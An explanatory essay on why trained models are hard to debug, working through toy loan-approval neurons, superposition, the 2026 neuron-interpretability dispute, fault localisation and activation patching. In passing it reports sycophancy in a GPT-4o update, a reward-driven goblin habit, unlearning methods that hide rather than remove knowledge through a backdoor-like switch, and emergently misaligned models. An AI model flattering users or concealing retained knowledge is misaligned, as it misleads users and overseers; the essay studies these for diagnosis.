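# Why the learned logic of AI models is hard to debug, and what SHAP and LIME can and cannot show

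## Programs, trained models and what debugging means

Debugging means finding out why a computer program gives a wrong result and changing the program so that it no longer does. In ordinary software, people wrote the instructions, so a wrong result usually leads back to an instruction that does not do what its writer meant. In machine learning, programmers write a procedure that adjusts a large set of numbers until the numbers reproduce a collection of examples, and those numbers then determine how the model behaves. *Bug Characterization in Machine Learning-based Systems* (2023) similarly distinguishes logic that developers encode directly from a function that a learning algorithm derives from data and applies to new cases. When that function gives a wrong answer, there may be no mistaken instruction to correct.

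The field of explainable AI tries to make such models understandable. Its two best-known methods for explaining single predictions are LIME, which fits a simple model around one prediction, and SHAP, which divides a prediction among its inputs by a rule from game theory. Developers often use them hoping to find faults. Whether they can reasonably expect to do so depends on what debugging requires and how much of that is available in a trained model.

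### A loan rule, written and learned

Take an invented lender who approves a loan only if the applicant's income is high and the applicant's debt is low. Each application has two input features, meaning items of data given to the model. The feature `high_income` is 1 for a high income and 0 otherwise; `low_debt` is 1 for a low debt and 0 otherwise. A programmer could write the rule like this:

```
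def approve(high_income, low_debt):
    if high_income == 1 and low_debt == 1:
        return 1
    return 0
```

An applicant who has both gets a 1, which means approval, and everyone else gets a 0. The word `and` expresses the lender's policy, and a reader can find it.

Now suppose that the lender has no written rule, only a file of past decisions. A single neuron can learn the rule from them. A neuron is a unit that multiplies each input by a number, adds up the results along with one constant, and passes the total through a simple function. In this case the function squeezes the total into the range from 0 to 1:

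```
score  = w1 × high_income + w2 × low_debt + b
output = 1 / (1 + e^(−score))
```

The lender approves if the output is above 0.5, which happens whenever the score is above zero. Training sets the numbers w1, w2 and b, which are the model's parameters, also called weights.

All three parameters start at zero, so every applicant gets an output of 0.5. The loss is a single number that grows as the outputs move away from the right answers in the examples. Gradient descent, the usual way to reduce the loss, calculates whether a small increase in each parameter would raise or lower it and how steeply, moves the parameters a little in the direction that lowers it, and repeats. With one example of each of the four possible applicants, and the usual loss for yes-or-no answers, the first step changes only b, which goes down because three of the four right answers are refusals. From the second step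 on, w1 and w2 rise. Long training brings the parameters close to 10, 10 and −15. The applicant with high income and low debt then has a score of 5 and an output of 0.99, while an applicant with only one of the two has a score of −5 and an output below 0.01.

The neuron now agrees with the code on every applicant, but in place of `and` it has three numbers, 10, 10 and −15, whose sum is positive only when both tens are counted. Anybody can work this out on paper with three parameters, but large language models have billions, in many layers of neurons. They also appear to use superposition, storing more concepts than they have neurons by letting the patterns of activity overlap.

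### Which steps of debugging survive

Software engineers have a settled vocabulary for debugging. In *Debugging*, Ko distinguishes a failure, behaviour that breaks the program's requirements, from a defect, the part of the program that may cause it. Debugging starts with a report of a failure. The programmer reproduces the failure, reduces the input to the smallest one that still triggers it, then finds the defect and repairs it.

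In *Scientific Debugging*, Zeller debugs a sorting program that receives the numbers 11 and 14 but prints 0 and 11. Zeller first confirms that the zero is in the program's memory, then finds that the sorting routine is called with a count of three items when there are only two. When Zeller pauses the program, changes the 3 to a 2 by hand and lets it continue, the output is correct. Zeller then corrects the line that passes a count one too large and runs the program again, and the failure is gone.

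The written loan rule would be even easier to debug. If someone had typed `or` instead of `and`, the program would approve an applicant with high income and high debt. A programmer would find the word within a minute, and four tests would check the fix for every possible applicant. Now suppose a trained neuron with parameters 10, 4 and −7 makes the same mistake.

This failure is easy to reproduce, since the score for this applicant is 3 every time. A language model's output is harder to reproduce because the model normally draws each token (a word or part of a word) at random from a probability distribution. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* notes that commercial services vary even at "temperature 0", the setting that should always take the most probable token. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) traces the variation to rounding. Computers round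 as they add, so the order of the additions affects the last digits, and the order can depend on which other requests share a batch on the server. When two tokens have almost equal scores, those digits determine which one is chosen. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports a test of one prompt on the model Qwen3-8B in five batch settings. In a batch of eight identical prompts, the answer differed from the run-alone answer starting at token 58, but the answers in the other three batches matched it. A test of one prompt can't show how common this is, but it does show that an exact rerun may require control of the server as well as the prompt.

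Cutting down the input also works for trained models. Ko's example shortens a seven-letter string to the two letters that matter, and a tester can shorten a prompt the same way.

The tester can also step through the computation, but learns much less from it. For the faulty neuron, the steps are 10 times 1, plus 4 times 0, minus 7, giving 3, and the arithmetic is all correct. In Ko's simplest search method, the programmer advances one instruction at a time until the program deviates from what its writer intended, but nobody intended particular values for these intermediate numbers. Zeller could see that a count of 3 was wrong because the variable had a meaning and the list had two items.

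The procedure breaks down at the search for a faulty line, because none of the three parameters, 10, 4 and −7, can be singled out as the wrong one. Lowering the 10 to 6 makes the neuron refuse the applicant and leaves the other three decisions unchanged, and so does lowering the −7 to −12. Either change fixes the error, and no correct value of w1 is written down anywhere to show which to choose. This neuron has only three parameters. For models of realistic size, *Bugs in Machine Learning-based Systems* (2022) describes it as hardly possible for humans to debug behaviour that the weights encode.

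Developers therefore usually repair a model by changing whatever produced its parameters, such as the examples or the loss, and training it again. This is close to the trial and error that *Teaching Machine Learning in K-12 Computing Education* (2021) rules out as a way to debug ordinary code. The last step, rerunning the tests, becomes more necessary because retraining can change every parameter, including those behind behaviour that nobody wanted to alter. It also becomes less conclusive, since no list of tests covers every prompt. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o that made it flatter users and endorse their doubts and anger. The company's standard evaluations had generally looked good, and so had a trial with a small group of users. Some expert testers felt that the model was slightly off, but no test in the release process measured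 sycophancy.

### Three sources of failure

However, a wrong output does not always come from the parameters, and it is worth finding its source before using any special method. The survey *Machine Learning Testing* (2019) warns that developers may have to look for bugs in the data, the learning program and the underlying software framework. For repair, it is more useful to distinguish defects in the training data, behaviour that a model learned from sound code and plausible data, and bugs in ordinary code, which are the only ones of the three that can be traced to a faulty line.

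A lot of ordinary code surrounds a model. It prepares the data, runs the training, serves the answers and adds standing instructions to what the user types. If the lender's web form sends a 1 for high debt when the model expects a 1 for low debt, even a perfect model will make bad decisions. Such bugs can be hard to notice. *A First Look at Bugs in LLM Inference Engines* (2025) examined the software that runs language models and sorted its bugs into 28 root causes. According to *Beyond Microservices* (2026), the study covered 929 bugs in five engines, and more than 35% of them led to symptoms such as incorrect outputs or hangs rather than a crash. Mistakes in a training set-up can be just as hard to notice. *Deep4ge* (2026), a collection of 14,227 recorded training runs, lists unstable optimisation and poor performance on new data among the typical symptoms, where a conventional program would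 have reported an error.

A bug in the code surrounding a model can look like a fault in the model itself. In the spring of 2026, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, complained that it had become forgetful and repetitive. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* explains that on 26 March engineers had shipped a change meant to save work when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. The program was supposed to delete the model's older reasoning once, but it did so on every turn for the rest of the session, so Claude had less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices. The bug had passed human and automated code review and several layers of tests, two unrelated experiments helped to hide it, and the engineers needed more than a week to confirm the cause. Still, it was an ordinary software bug that they could trace to a specific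 code change, and they fixed it in a new version of the program on 10 April.

The same investigation found a fault in the standing instructions. *A Taxonomy of Prompt Defects in LLM Systems* (2025) treats such instructions as a kind of source code written in ambiguous language. Anthropic's engineers removed lines one at a time and measured the effect. An instruction to keep final responses to 100 words or fewer, and text between tool calls to 25 or fewer, was associated with a 3% drop on one evaluation. Here too the engineers could delete a line, but nobody could have learned how it affected the quality of the code just by reading it.

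Defects in training data are harder to undo. Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masri (2025), in *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers*, traced the meaningless term "vegetative electron microscopy" to two articles from the 1950s, where scanning had joined words from neighbouring columns. A translation error probably helped spread the term later, since the Farsi words for "vegetative" and "scanning" differ by a single dot. Given snippets of the original articles, GPT-3 consistently continued them with the nonsense term. The older GPT-2 and BERT did not, while the later GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 still did. Snoswell and colleagues think the term most likely entered the training data through a large public collection of scraped web pages. A defect like this comes from a specific bad record, though someone has to find it among millions of gigabytes. Correcting the record does not change a model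 that has already been trained on it.

In the remaining case, nothing upstream looks broken. Suppose every decision in the lender's file is correct, but the file contains no applicant with both high income and high debt. Income alone then separates the approvals from the refusals. If the three remaining kinds of applicant are equally common, gradient descent arrives at parameters of about 10 for income, 0.6 for debt and −5.6 for the constant. The neuron gets every example right, but it will also approve a high-income applicant with high debt, with an output of 0.99. The gap is a data defect in hindsight, but someone checking the file for errors would have found none.

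OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) documents a habit that probably belongs here. From GPT-5.1 onwards, the company's models mentioned goblins and gremlins more and more often. The "Nerdy" personality, a style users could select, accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions. During training, OpenAI had scored the model's answers with several reward signals and adjusted the model towards the higher-scoring ones. The signal meant to encourage the Nerdy style favoured answers with these creatures in 76.2% of the datasets checked. The habit then spread to answers without the Nerdy instruction, and some of the model's own text about goblins ended up in later training data, which makes the problem hard to separate from a data defect. OpenAI does not identify any faulty code. It retired the personality, removed the reward signal and filtered the data, but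 GPT-5.5 was already in training, so the company gave that model an instruction to curb the goblin mentions.

OpenAI's investigators found the cause by comparing outputs and rewards, which they could do because they had run the training. Many people who need to know why a model did something have only the finished model.

### Explaining a finished model

A post-hoc explanation accounts for a model's output after training, without changing the model. A global explanation describes how the model behaves overall, while a local explanation covers one output. For the lender's first neuron, "it approves applicants who have both high income and low debt" is global, and "it approved this applicant because she had both" is local. LIME and SHAP give local explanations called attributions, which score each input feature for its part in that prediction.

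*Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (Martens, Shmueli and colleagues, 2026) stresses that such methods use a separate algorithm whose output can be wrong about the model. For example, an explanation of a credit decision might cite stable employment when the model doesn't use employment. That explanation lacks faithfulness, which is the degree to which an explanation matches what the model actually computes. The paper also distinguishes why a system refused someone credit from why that person is not creditworthy. A faithful explanation gives only the system's reason for the refusal, which may be a bad one.

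Debugging depends on finding a model's bad reasons. One of the lender's neurons learned the rule, while the other, whose training file had a gap, learned to rely almost only on income. Both approve the applicant with high income and low debt, with an output of 0.99. An explanation that gave income and debt equal credit would match the lender's policy in both cases, but it would be unfaithful to the second neuron and hide its fault.

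## How a model's logic is spread across its parameters

The fault in the lender's second neuron is visible in its parameters. It has a weight of 10 for income and only 0.6 for debt, while the neuron that learned the rule has 10 for both. A single neuron is easy to read this way because it has one output and one weight for each input. The weights become harder to read when several neurons, or even two, produce the output together.

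### One parameter, two behaviours

Suppose the lender wants two outputs. The first is approval, by the same rule as before. The second tells the office to send the application to a member of staff, which should happen whenever the applicant has at least one point in their favour. Applicants with one point get a second look, and for applicants with both, a person confirms the approval. Write x1 for `high_income` and x2 for `low_debt`. Each of the two neurons uses a function called ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative numbers into zero:

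```
h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2)
h2 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1)

approval        = h2
send to a human = h1 − h2
```

For the four possible applicants this gives:

| High income | Low debt | h1 | h2 | Approval | Send to a human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Both outputs are right every time. The first neuron counts the points in the applicant's favour, and the second is active only when there are two. Neither neuron stands for "at least one point". The first comes closest, but its value is 2 for the applicant who has both. The network gets the concept by subtracting the second neuron's activity from the first's, so the concept has a distributed representation, meaning one that involves several neurons. If h1 and h2 are the coordinates of a point, the concept corresponds to an arrow from (0, 0) to (1, −1),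 which researchers call a concept direction.

Suppose a developer wants to make approval stricter and changes the −1 in the second neuron to −1.5. Applicants with one point or none get the same outputs as before. For the applicant with both, h2 falls to 0.5, so approval falls to 0.5 too, which is no longer above the lender's threshold. The same parameter also affects the other output, h1 − h2, which rises from 1 to 1.5. If the office only checks whether that number is above 0.5, nobody will notice. But if the office sorts its queue by that number, this applicant moves to the front, ahead of the borderline cases that most need a person's attention.

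With the whole network on one screen, the developer could do better by leaving the −1 alone and halving the weight that carries h2 to the approval output. Approval would still fall to 0.5 and the other output would stay at 1. This works because the last weight before an output affects only that output, but most weights in a large network sit many layers earlier. A language model also has no separate output for approval, politeness or arithmetic, since all its behaviours go through the same scores for the next token. According to Anthropic's *decomposing language models into understandable components*, researchers know the arithmetic of every neuron exactly but not why it leads to the behaviour they see, so they struggle to diagnose failures or fix them.

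### Why a single weight has no fixed meaning

A parameter's value has no fixed meaning, because many different parameter settings compute exactly the same function. A constant of −1.5, for example, is not always a strict one.

The simplest way to get another parameter setting is to reorder the neurons. Swapping h1 and h2, along with their weights, leaves every output unchanged. A layer of ten neurons has 3,628,800 possible orders, all with the same outputs, so a neuron's position is an arbitrary result of training.

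Rescaling is less obvious. ReLU gives twice the output for twice the input, so one can double every number that goes into the second neuron and halve every weight that leads out of it:

```
h2 = ReLU(2·x1 + 2·x2 − 2)

approval        = 0.5·h2
send to a human = h1 − 0.5·h2
```

The applicant with both points now has an h2 of 2, and the two outputs are still 1 and 1. Any other positive factor would also leave the outputs unchanged, so the constant that began as −1 could be −50 or −0.01 without changing what the network does. Someone who finds a constant of −1.5 therefore cannot tell whether it sets a strict or lenient threshold without looking at the weights around it.

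This argument applies to weights but not to neurons. Reordering and rescaling the neurons leaves each one active for the same applicants. But if the network mixed them by applying ReLU to the sum and the difference of the two original totals, no choice of outgoing weights would recover the approval output. Because ReLU acts on each neuron separately, the individual neurons have a special status, which researchers call a privileged basis.

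In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for the parts of the model Llama 3.1 8B that make a verb agree with its subject. They needed about 100 times fewer units when they searched among the neurons than when they searched a layer's output, where the neurons' contributions have already been added together and the axes have no special status. Neurons are therefore a sensible place to look for meaning, even if single weights are not. Researchers looked there first, but for years the results were mostly disappointing.

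### Three concepts in two dimensions

Many neurons seem to be polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes one that responds, depending on context, to city names, date formats, programming-language tokens and proper names. The leading explanation has been superposition, in which a network stores more concepts than it has neurons.

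Suppose a network must keep track of three unusual things about an application: a past bankruptcy, a missing signature and a foreign address. It has only two neurons for this, whose activity can be positive or negative. Give each concept an arrow of length 1, with 120 degrees between any two arrows:

```
bankruptcy         A = ( 1,    0   )
missing signature  B = (−0.5,  0.87)
foreign address    C = (−0.5, −0.87)
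```

The network stores the concepts that are present by adding their arrows. It reads one back by taking the dot product of the stored point and that concept's arrow, which means multiplying their matching coordinates and adding the two products, and then applying ReLU to the result. The dot product of an arrow with itself is 1, and the dot product of any two different arrows is −0.5, which is the overlap between their concepts.

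If only the bankruptcy is present, the three readings are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. ReLU turns the negative readings into zero, which leaves the correct values of 1, 0 and 0. If the signature is also missing, each of the two concepts adds 1 to its own reading and −0.5 to the other's, so both read 0.5. The foreign address reads −1, which ReLU turns into zero. The network recovers the right two concepts, but at half strength. If all three are present, the arrows cancel out, and the stored point is the same as for an application with none of them.

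The triangle's advantage depends on how rare the concepts are. If each appears independently in 1% of applications, two or more coincide in about 3 applications in 10,000, and the triangle would misread those. A network that gave the first two concepts a neuron each and ignored the third would misread about 1 in 100. If each concept appeared in half of applications, both arrangements would misread half of them, and if the concepts were more common than that, the triangle would do worse.

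Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, tested whether training finds arrangements like this without being told to. They trained small networks on artificial data to compress a long list of concepts and then reconstruct it. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a review of the field, gives the model in two lines:

```
h  = W x
x′ = ReLU(Wᵀ h + b)
```

Here x lists how strongly each concept is present, h is the shorter list of activities, and x′ is the reconstruction. Each column of the table of weights W is one concept's arrow, so the first line adds the arrows and the second reads the concepts back, with constants b that can help suppress small overlaps. The review lists the model's assumptions: concepts are rare, there are far more of them than neurons, and some matter more than others.

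Under those conditions, the small networks learned to overlap their concepts. *Toy Models of Superposition* reports that this happened through a phase change, an abrupt switch as conditions varied, and that the arrows formed regular geometric shapes such as triangles. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) states the favourable conditions as a chain of inequalities. There must be far fewer concepts active at one time than neurons, far fewer neurons than concepts in total, and far fewer concepts than combinations in which they occur.

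Superposition would explain polysemantic neurons. In the triangle, the first neuron has an activity of 1 for a bankruptcy and −0.5 for either of the other concepts, so it responds to all three. But a toy model only shows what a network can do, and showing that large models do the same takes separate evidence. As the post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out, polysemantic neurons have been observed, but superposition is only one possible explanation for them. Two concepts could lie along the two diagonals of a pair of neurons, with no overlap between them, and both neurons would still respond to both concepts.

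The explanation was still influential. Anthropic (2023) concluded that the neuron is not a natural unit for human understanding, and much of the field moved to sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to rewrite a model's activity as a much longer list of learned features, only a few of which are active at a time. Arora and colleagues note that the learned features only approximate the original model, leaving an error that nobody can interpret, and that some features are polysemantic too.

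Directions are also less dependable than the triangle suggests, because a direction, like a weight, can lack a fixed meaning. Researchers often steer a model by adding an arrow to its internal activity, assuming that the arrow stands for one concept and its length for the amount of that concept. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trained a single arrow that steered a model towards a different task at each of four lengths. Hewitt also found pairs of arrows that each worked for one task but, when added together, steered the model towards an unrelated one. Hewitt set out to find arrows like these, so the experiments don't show how common they are in ordinary use.

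### The 2026 dispute over neurons

In October 2026, Cammarata, who had helped establish the standard view, came out against it in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, argues that researchers misread the original evidence for superposition and that most neurons are understandable as they are. Each neuron has two poles, one for positive activity and one for negative. From preliminary audits of the open model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and between 2% and 4% are not yet understood.

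Earlier figures were much lower. Cammarata recalls that in 2023 Anthropic's raters gave the median neuron of a small language model 0 points out of 14, meaning they had no idea what it did. In the same year, a project Cammarata had started at OpenAI found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. The essay attributes the difference to better tools and more modern models.

The way of counting may also explain part of it. In the triangle example, the positive pole of the first neuron stands for a bankruptcy alone, and its negative pole for either of the other two concepts. The positive pole of the second neuron stands for a missing signature, and its negative pole for a foreign address. Three of the four poles therefore have a single job, even though the network is a clear case of superposition. A high share of single-job poles does not rule out superposition, at least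 when the overlap is this mild. Cammarata also acknowledges how much the number depends on judgement. A neuron for the *Titanic* responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, and whether that is one job or several depends on how weak a response one counts.

Cammarata's more convincing evidence concerns how the mixtures arise. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy" at all. A list of the things that activate this neuron looks arbitrary unless you have watched it develop. Cammarata also retrained InceptionV1, an early image model in whose last layer almost no neuron made sense, using later improvements to its architecture but the same size and training data. In the retrained model, Cammarata found 99–100% of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret. If crowding caused the mixtures, smaller versions should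 have had more unrelated concepts per neuron. Instead, across a 300-fold range of sizes, they had coarser concepts, such as one neuron for many kinds of car. This is good evidence against superposition in that model, though an image classifier has much less to store than a language model.

Two technical studies followed in November. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, also from Goodfire, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the expert layers of the model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, choosing them afresh each time the model ran. The model's loss rose by only 2.9%. Most neurons had either a single role or one role whose effects far outweighed those of the others. The researchers then had AI agents write short descriptions of neurons, which a judge model used to predict whether a neuron would fire in a passage. Its predictions were 95% accurate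 when tested against random text. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

Earlier work had mostly studied what makes a neuron fire. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (2026), Shone and Dunlap, working in Anthropic's fellowship programme, studied what a neuron adds to the model's output when it fires. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B fires for both the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases it adds the name "John", although the inputs seem unrelated. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. A neuron could still add different things on different occasions, so this finding doesn't establish that each neuron has only one meaning. It does show that some of the earlier confusion came from looking only at the input side.

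Both camps may be right about different parts of the model. A language model also has a residual stream, a running total that every layer reads from and adds its results to. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like superposition in the residual stream, where the need for compression is much greater, but not in the neurons, where interference would cause too much noise. If that is correct, someone could interpret the neurons and still have trouble working out how they affect one another.

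### What readable neurons would solve

Readable neurons in a trained network would be something like the meaningful variables that let Zeller spot the wrong count in the sorting program. If the *Titanic* neuron were active during a question about income tax, a developer would at least have something to investigate.

There is some evidence that this helps. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) chose neurons by what activates them and what they add, and used them to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than searching for keywords or similar passages, though usually not as well as classifiers trained on labelled examples. They also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in models that had received further training.

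But the lender's two neurons were readable from the start. One counts points and the other detects a pair of them, yet the change from −1 to −1.5 still altered two outputs. Knowing what a neuron means helps a developer predict what a change to it might disturb, but doesn't prevent the disturbance.

Arora and colleagues give the most encouraging figure for how many neurons a behaviour involves. For each kind of sentence, they took 300 pairs such as "The parents", which needs "are", and "The parent", which needs "is", and scored every neuron for its effect on the choice of verb. They kept the highest-scoring neurons, set all the others to their average activity and tested the result on 40 new pairs. Keeping about 200 neurons preserved almost all of the model's preference for the right verb, and setting only those 200 to their averages removed almost all of it. A person could inspect 200 neurons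 in a few days, but this is one of the narrowest behaviours anyone could choose, with a single correct answer and sentences built from templates. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get even a single fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although those neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact.

*LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, by the pseudonymous inneratom-ai (2026), measured how many neurons 23 open models had to keep active to predict each token without raising loss by more than 2.9%, the rise in Goodfire's study. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the largest has 36 times as many neurons, so the number it needed rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000 per token. The number also rose with size in the three other families of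 conventional design, sixfold in Qwen3 but only 1.4-fold in Granite.

These 286,000 neurons support the whole prediction, including grammar, topic and style, rather than any one behaviour. A behaviour as broad as the flattery that OpenAI had to remove from GPT-4o presumably involves far more neurons than the 200 used for verb agreement, and could easily involve thousands. Reading accurate descriptions of thousands of neurons would be possible, especially with AI agents, but someone would still have to work out which combination of neurons produced the flattery.

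It would also require reading the connections between neurons, where superposition may still cause trouble. Suppose one part of a network writes "bankruptcy" into a shared total along arrow A, and another part reads "missing signature" along arrow B. Multiplying the two arrows gives −0.5, so anyone who calculates the connection will conclude that a bankruptcy suppresses the signature check, even though the number may be there only because three arrows have to fit into two dimensions. If the two never occur together in real applications, the connection makes no difference. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, call such connections interference weights when they are useless or harmful to the model's behaviour. They warn that these weights can be large, and that the problem would remain even if researchers had a perfect list of the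 model's concepts. Anthropic had earlier found many connections in Claude 3.5 Haiku that went unused over millions of tokens because the two features they joined were never active together.

According to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), Anthropic's interpretability team used to aim mainly to break models down completely into understandable components. It now gives more of its effort to work that can help with safety soon, such as finding the causes of particular unwanted behaviours. Lindsey cites the growing need for such investigations as a reason for the change and does not describe the older aim as a failure.

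### Equal scores, different rules

Reordering a model's neurons or rescaling its weights can change the parameters without changing the function, which matters only to someone trying to interpret the parameters. Underspecification, where several different functions fit the available data equally well, is more serious because a model's test score does not show which of them it has learned.

The lender's file without a high-income, high-debt applicant is an example. A single neuron with weights w1 and w2 and constant b gets every case in that file right if it meets three conditions:

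```
b < 0              (neither point: refuse)
w2 + b < 0         (low debt only: refuse)
w1 + w2 + b > 0    (both points: approve)
```

The neuron with parameters 10, 10 and −15 meets the three conditions, and so does the one with 10, 0.6 and −5.6. If the lender tests both on applicants drawn from the same file, both score 100%. The decision for the kind of applicant missing from the file depends on whether w1 + b is above zero, which the three conditions don't determine. The sum is −5 for the first neuron, which refuses this applicant, and 4.4 for the second, which approves.

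Adding the missing applicant to the tests would expose the difference. But even a complete set of tests is complete only for the inputs that people expect. Compare two ways of computing approval:

```
network 1:  approval = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1)
network 2:  approval = ReLU(x1) − ReLU(x1 − x2)
```

Both networks give the right answer for all four applicants. The first adds the two inputs and subtracts one, while the second takes the smaller input. If the lender replaces the yes-or-no codes with grades between 0 and 1, an applicant might have 0.7 for income and 0.7 for debt. The first network gives 0.4, a refusal, and the second gives 0.7, an approval. Neither has a bug, because the four original examples don't determine the right decision for this applicant.

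Ordinary training can produce such differences by chance. A network with several neurons in a layer has to start from random parameters, because two neurons that started with identical parameters, including their outgoing weights, would be adjusted identically at every training step and stay identical. Two runs with the same data and code therefore start from different parameters and may learn different functions. If the resulting models have equal test scores, a developer can't use those scores to choose between them.

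Some developers try to make models forget dangerous knowledge, and they check the result with a test on which a low score counts as success. A model can score low because the knowledge is gone or because it has learned to withhold it. In the second part of their study, Shone and Dunlap examined publicly available models that had been through several such procedures for cybersecurity knowledge. Most of the methods appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it, through a mechanism similar to a backdoor, a learned switch that changes a model's behaviour when some trigger is present. Examining the models' neurons helped to reveal this, which the test score could not do.

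But descriptions of neurons have the same weakness as test scores, because they too are based on a limited collection of texts. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, a response to the Goodfire studies, testingthewaters (2026) asks which prompts and documents the results came from, and whether they would hold for gibberish, for attempts to trick a model into misbehaving, or for patterns in the prompt that are new to the model. Two descriptions of a neuron can fit every passage in the collection and still give different predictions for these kinds of input, where a developer is most likely to be looking for a fault.

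## Tracing a wrong output to its cause inside a network

Programmers don't always have to read a whole program to find its fault. In spectrum-based fault localisation, a tool runs many tests, records which statements each test executes, and ranks the statements by how closely their use coincides with failure. *Pecker* (2026) lists Tarantula among the popular formulas for this ranking. The calculation carries over to a network if neurons take the place of statements and a neuron counts as used when its activity is above a chosen threshold:

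```
suspicion = f / (f + p)

f = share of failing runs in which the neuron is active
p = share of passing runs in which the neuron is active
```

Suppose the lender's two-neuron network had come out of training with a weight of 2 for income in h2, where the correct network has a 1:

```
h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2)
h2 = ReLU(2·x1 + x2 − 1)

approval = h2
```

The applicant with high income and high debt now gets an approval of 1, which is wrong, and the other three decisions are right. Both neurons are active in the failing run. In the three passing runs, h1 is active twice and h2 once, so h1 has a suspicion of 0.6 and h2 has 0.75. The faulty neuron, h2, has the higher score. But h1 scores 0.6 despite having no effect on approval, because the formula measures how a neuron's activity coincides with failure, which can happen without the neuron contributing to it.

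The formula does worse when the fault is a neuron that stays silent. Take the network that computes approval as the smaller of the two inputs, and suppose training had added a constant of −1 to one of its neurons:

```
g1 = ReLU(x1)
g2 = ReLU(x1 − x2 − 1)

approval = g1 − g2
```

g2 is meant to cancel the approval when income and debt are both high. With the extra −1 it never fires, so the same applicant gets the same wrong approval. A neuron that never fires has no suspicion score, so g2 has none, while g1, which works correctly, scores 0.75.

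### Fault localisation with and without a healthy copy

*VoxelSBFL* (2026) describes an earlier system, DeepFault, that applied these measures to neurons in real networks and then generated new inputs to exercise the most suspicious ones. *VoxelSBFL* itself divides a robot's workspace into small cubes and scores each cube by comparing how often the robot's tool passes through it in failed and successful attempts. The scores help predict failures on new paths and show a developer where the robot fails, but they don't identify which parameter to change.

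*Shapley-Guided Neural Repair Approach via Derivative-Free Optimization* (2026) compares a faulty network with a clean one. Its procedure scores whole layers first, then the neurons within the suspicious layers, and treats the weights and constant that feed a suspicious neuron as candidates for repair. Comparison with a clean copy would reveal the silent g2, because it is active in one network and not in the other. A developer who had a clean copy could usually just go back to using it, so the comparison is most useful when an update has broken something and the developer wants to keep the rest of the update.

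### Copying activity from one run into another

Activation patching tests whether an internal value that coincides with a wrong output helps cause it. A researcher runs the model on one input it handles correctly and one it gets wrong, then copies a single internal value from the correct run into the failing one. The researcher lets the failing run continue and measures how much the output changes. Zeller did much the same when he corrected the count in the paused sorting program.

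In the network with the silent neuron, the failing run has a g1 of 1 and a g2 of 0. The result of patching depends on where the correct values come from:

| Source of the copied value | Copy g1 | Copy g2 |
|---|---|---|
| Same faulty network, applicant with low income and high debt | Refuses | Still approves |
| Healthy network, same applicant | Still approves | Refuses |

Both rows are accurate. The two applicants in the faulty network differ in income, which g1 carries, while the faulty and healthy networks differ in the broken constant, whose effect shows up in g2. Patching finds the part that accounts for the difference between two runs, so someone who picks an unsuitable correct run can get a clear answer to the wrong question. Patching can also miss a cause that has a duplicate. If either of two neurons were enough to produce an approval, replacing only one would not change the output.

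Every patch also needs its own run of the model, or at least of the layers after the patch. This is too slow for a search over millions of internal features, so researchers often estimate the effect instead. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, start with the features of a sparse autoencoder and ask how much less likely an answer would become if one feature returned to its average activity. Their estimate for each feature is

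```
estimated effect = −(slope of the loss) × (activity − average activity)
```

The slope measures how the loss on that answer responds to a very small change in the feature. One calculation gives the slopes for all features at once, so the method takes little compute. It assumes that the slope stays about the same all the way to the average, and Dupre la Tour and Mossing warn that this is a poor assumption on the flat part of a curve. For example, the lender's original neuron, with parameters 10, 10 and −15, gives the applicant with both points a score of 5 and an output of 0.99, where the curve is almost flat. The slope-based estimate is that removing the high income would lower the output by about 0.07, but removing it actually lowers the output by 0.99.

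Dupre la Tour and Mossing applied their estimate to a model that OpenAI had trained to give inaccurate health information and that had started to misbehave in other ways. They collected 35 pairs of answers, one bad and one acceptable answer to the same prompt, and kept the 100 features whose estimated effects differed most between the bad and acceptable answers. They compared these with the 100 features whose activity differed most between this model and a well-behaved one. To test both sets, they steered the model with each feature, in either direction, and graded the new answers. More of the features chosen by estimated effect could increase or reduce misbehaviour, and their average effect was larger. They got the same result with 148 pairs from a model that sometimes endorsed users' beliefs when it shouldn't have. This is good evidence that differences in activity alone, which the suspicion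 formula also relies on, are a weak guide to causes.

The same feature ranked first in both cases, though a shared cause was not apparent from the two complaints. The feature responds to inflammatory political writing, and adding it raised misalignment by 53% in one test and undesirable agreement by 40% in the other.

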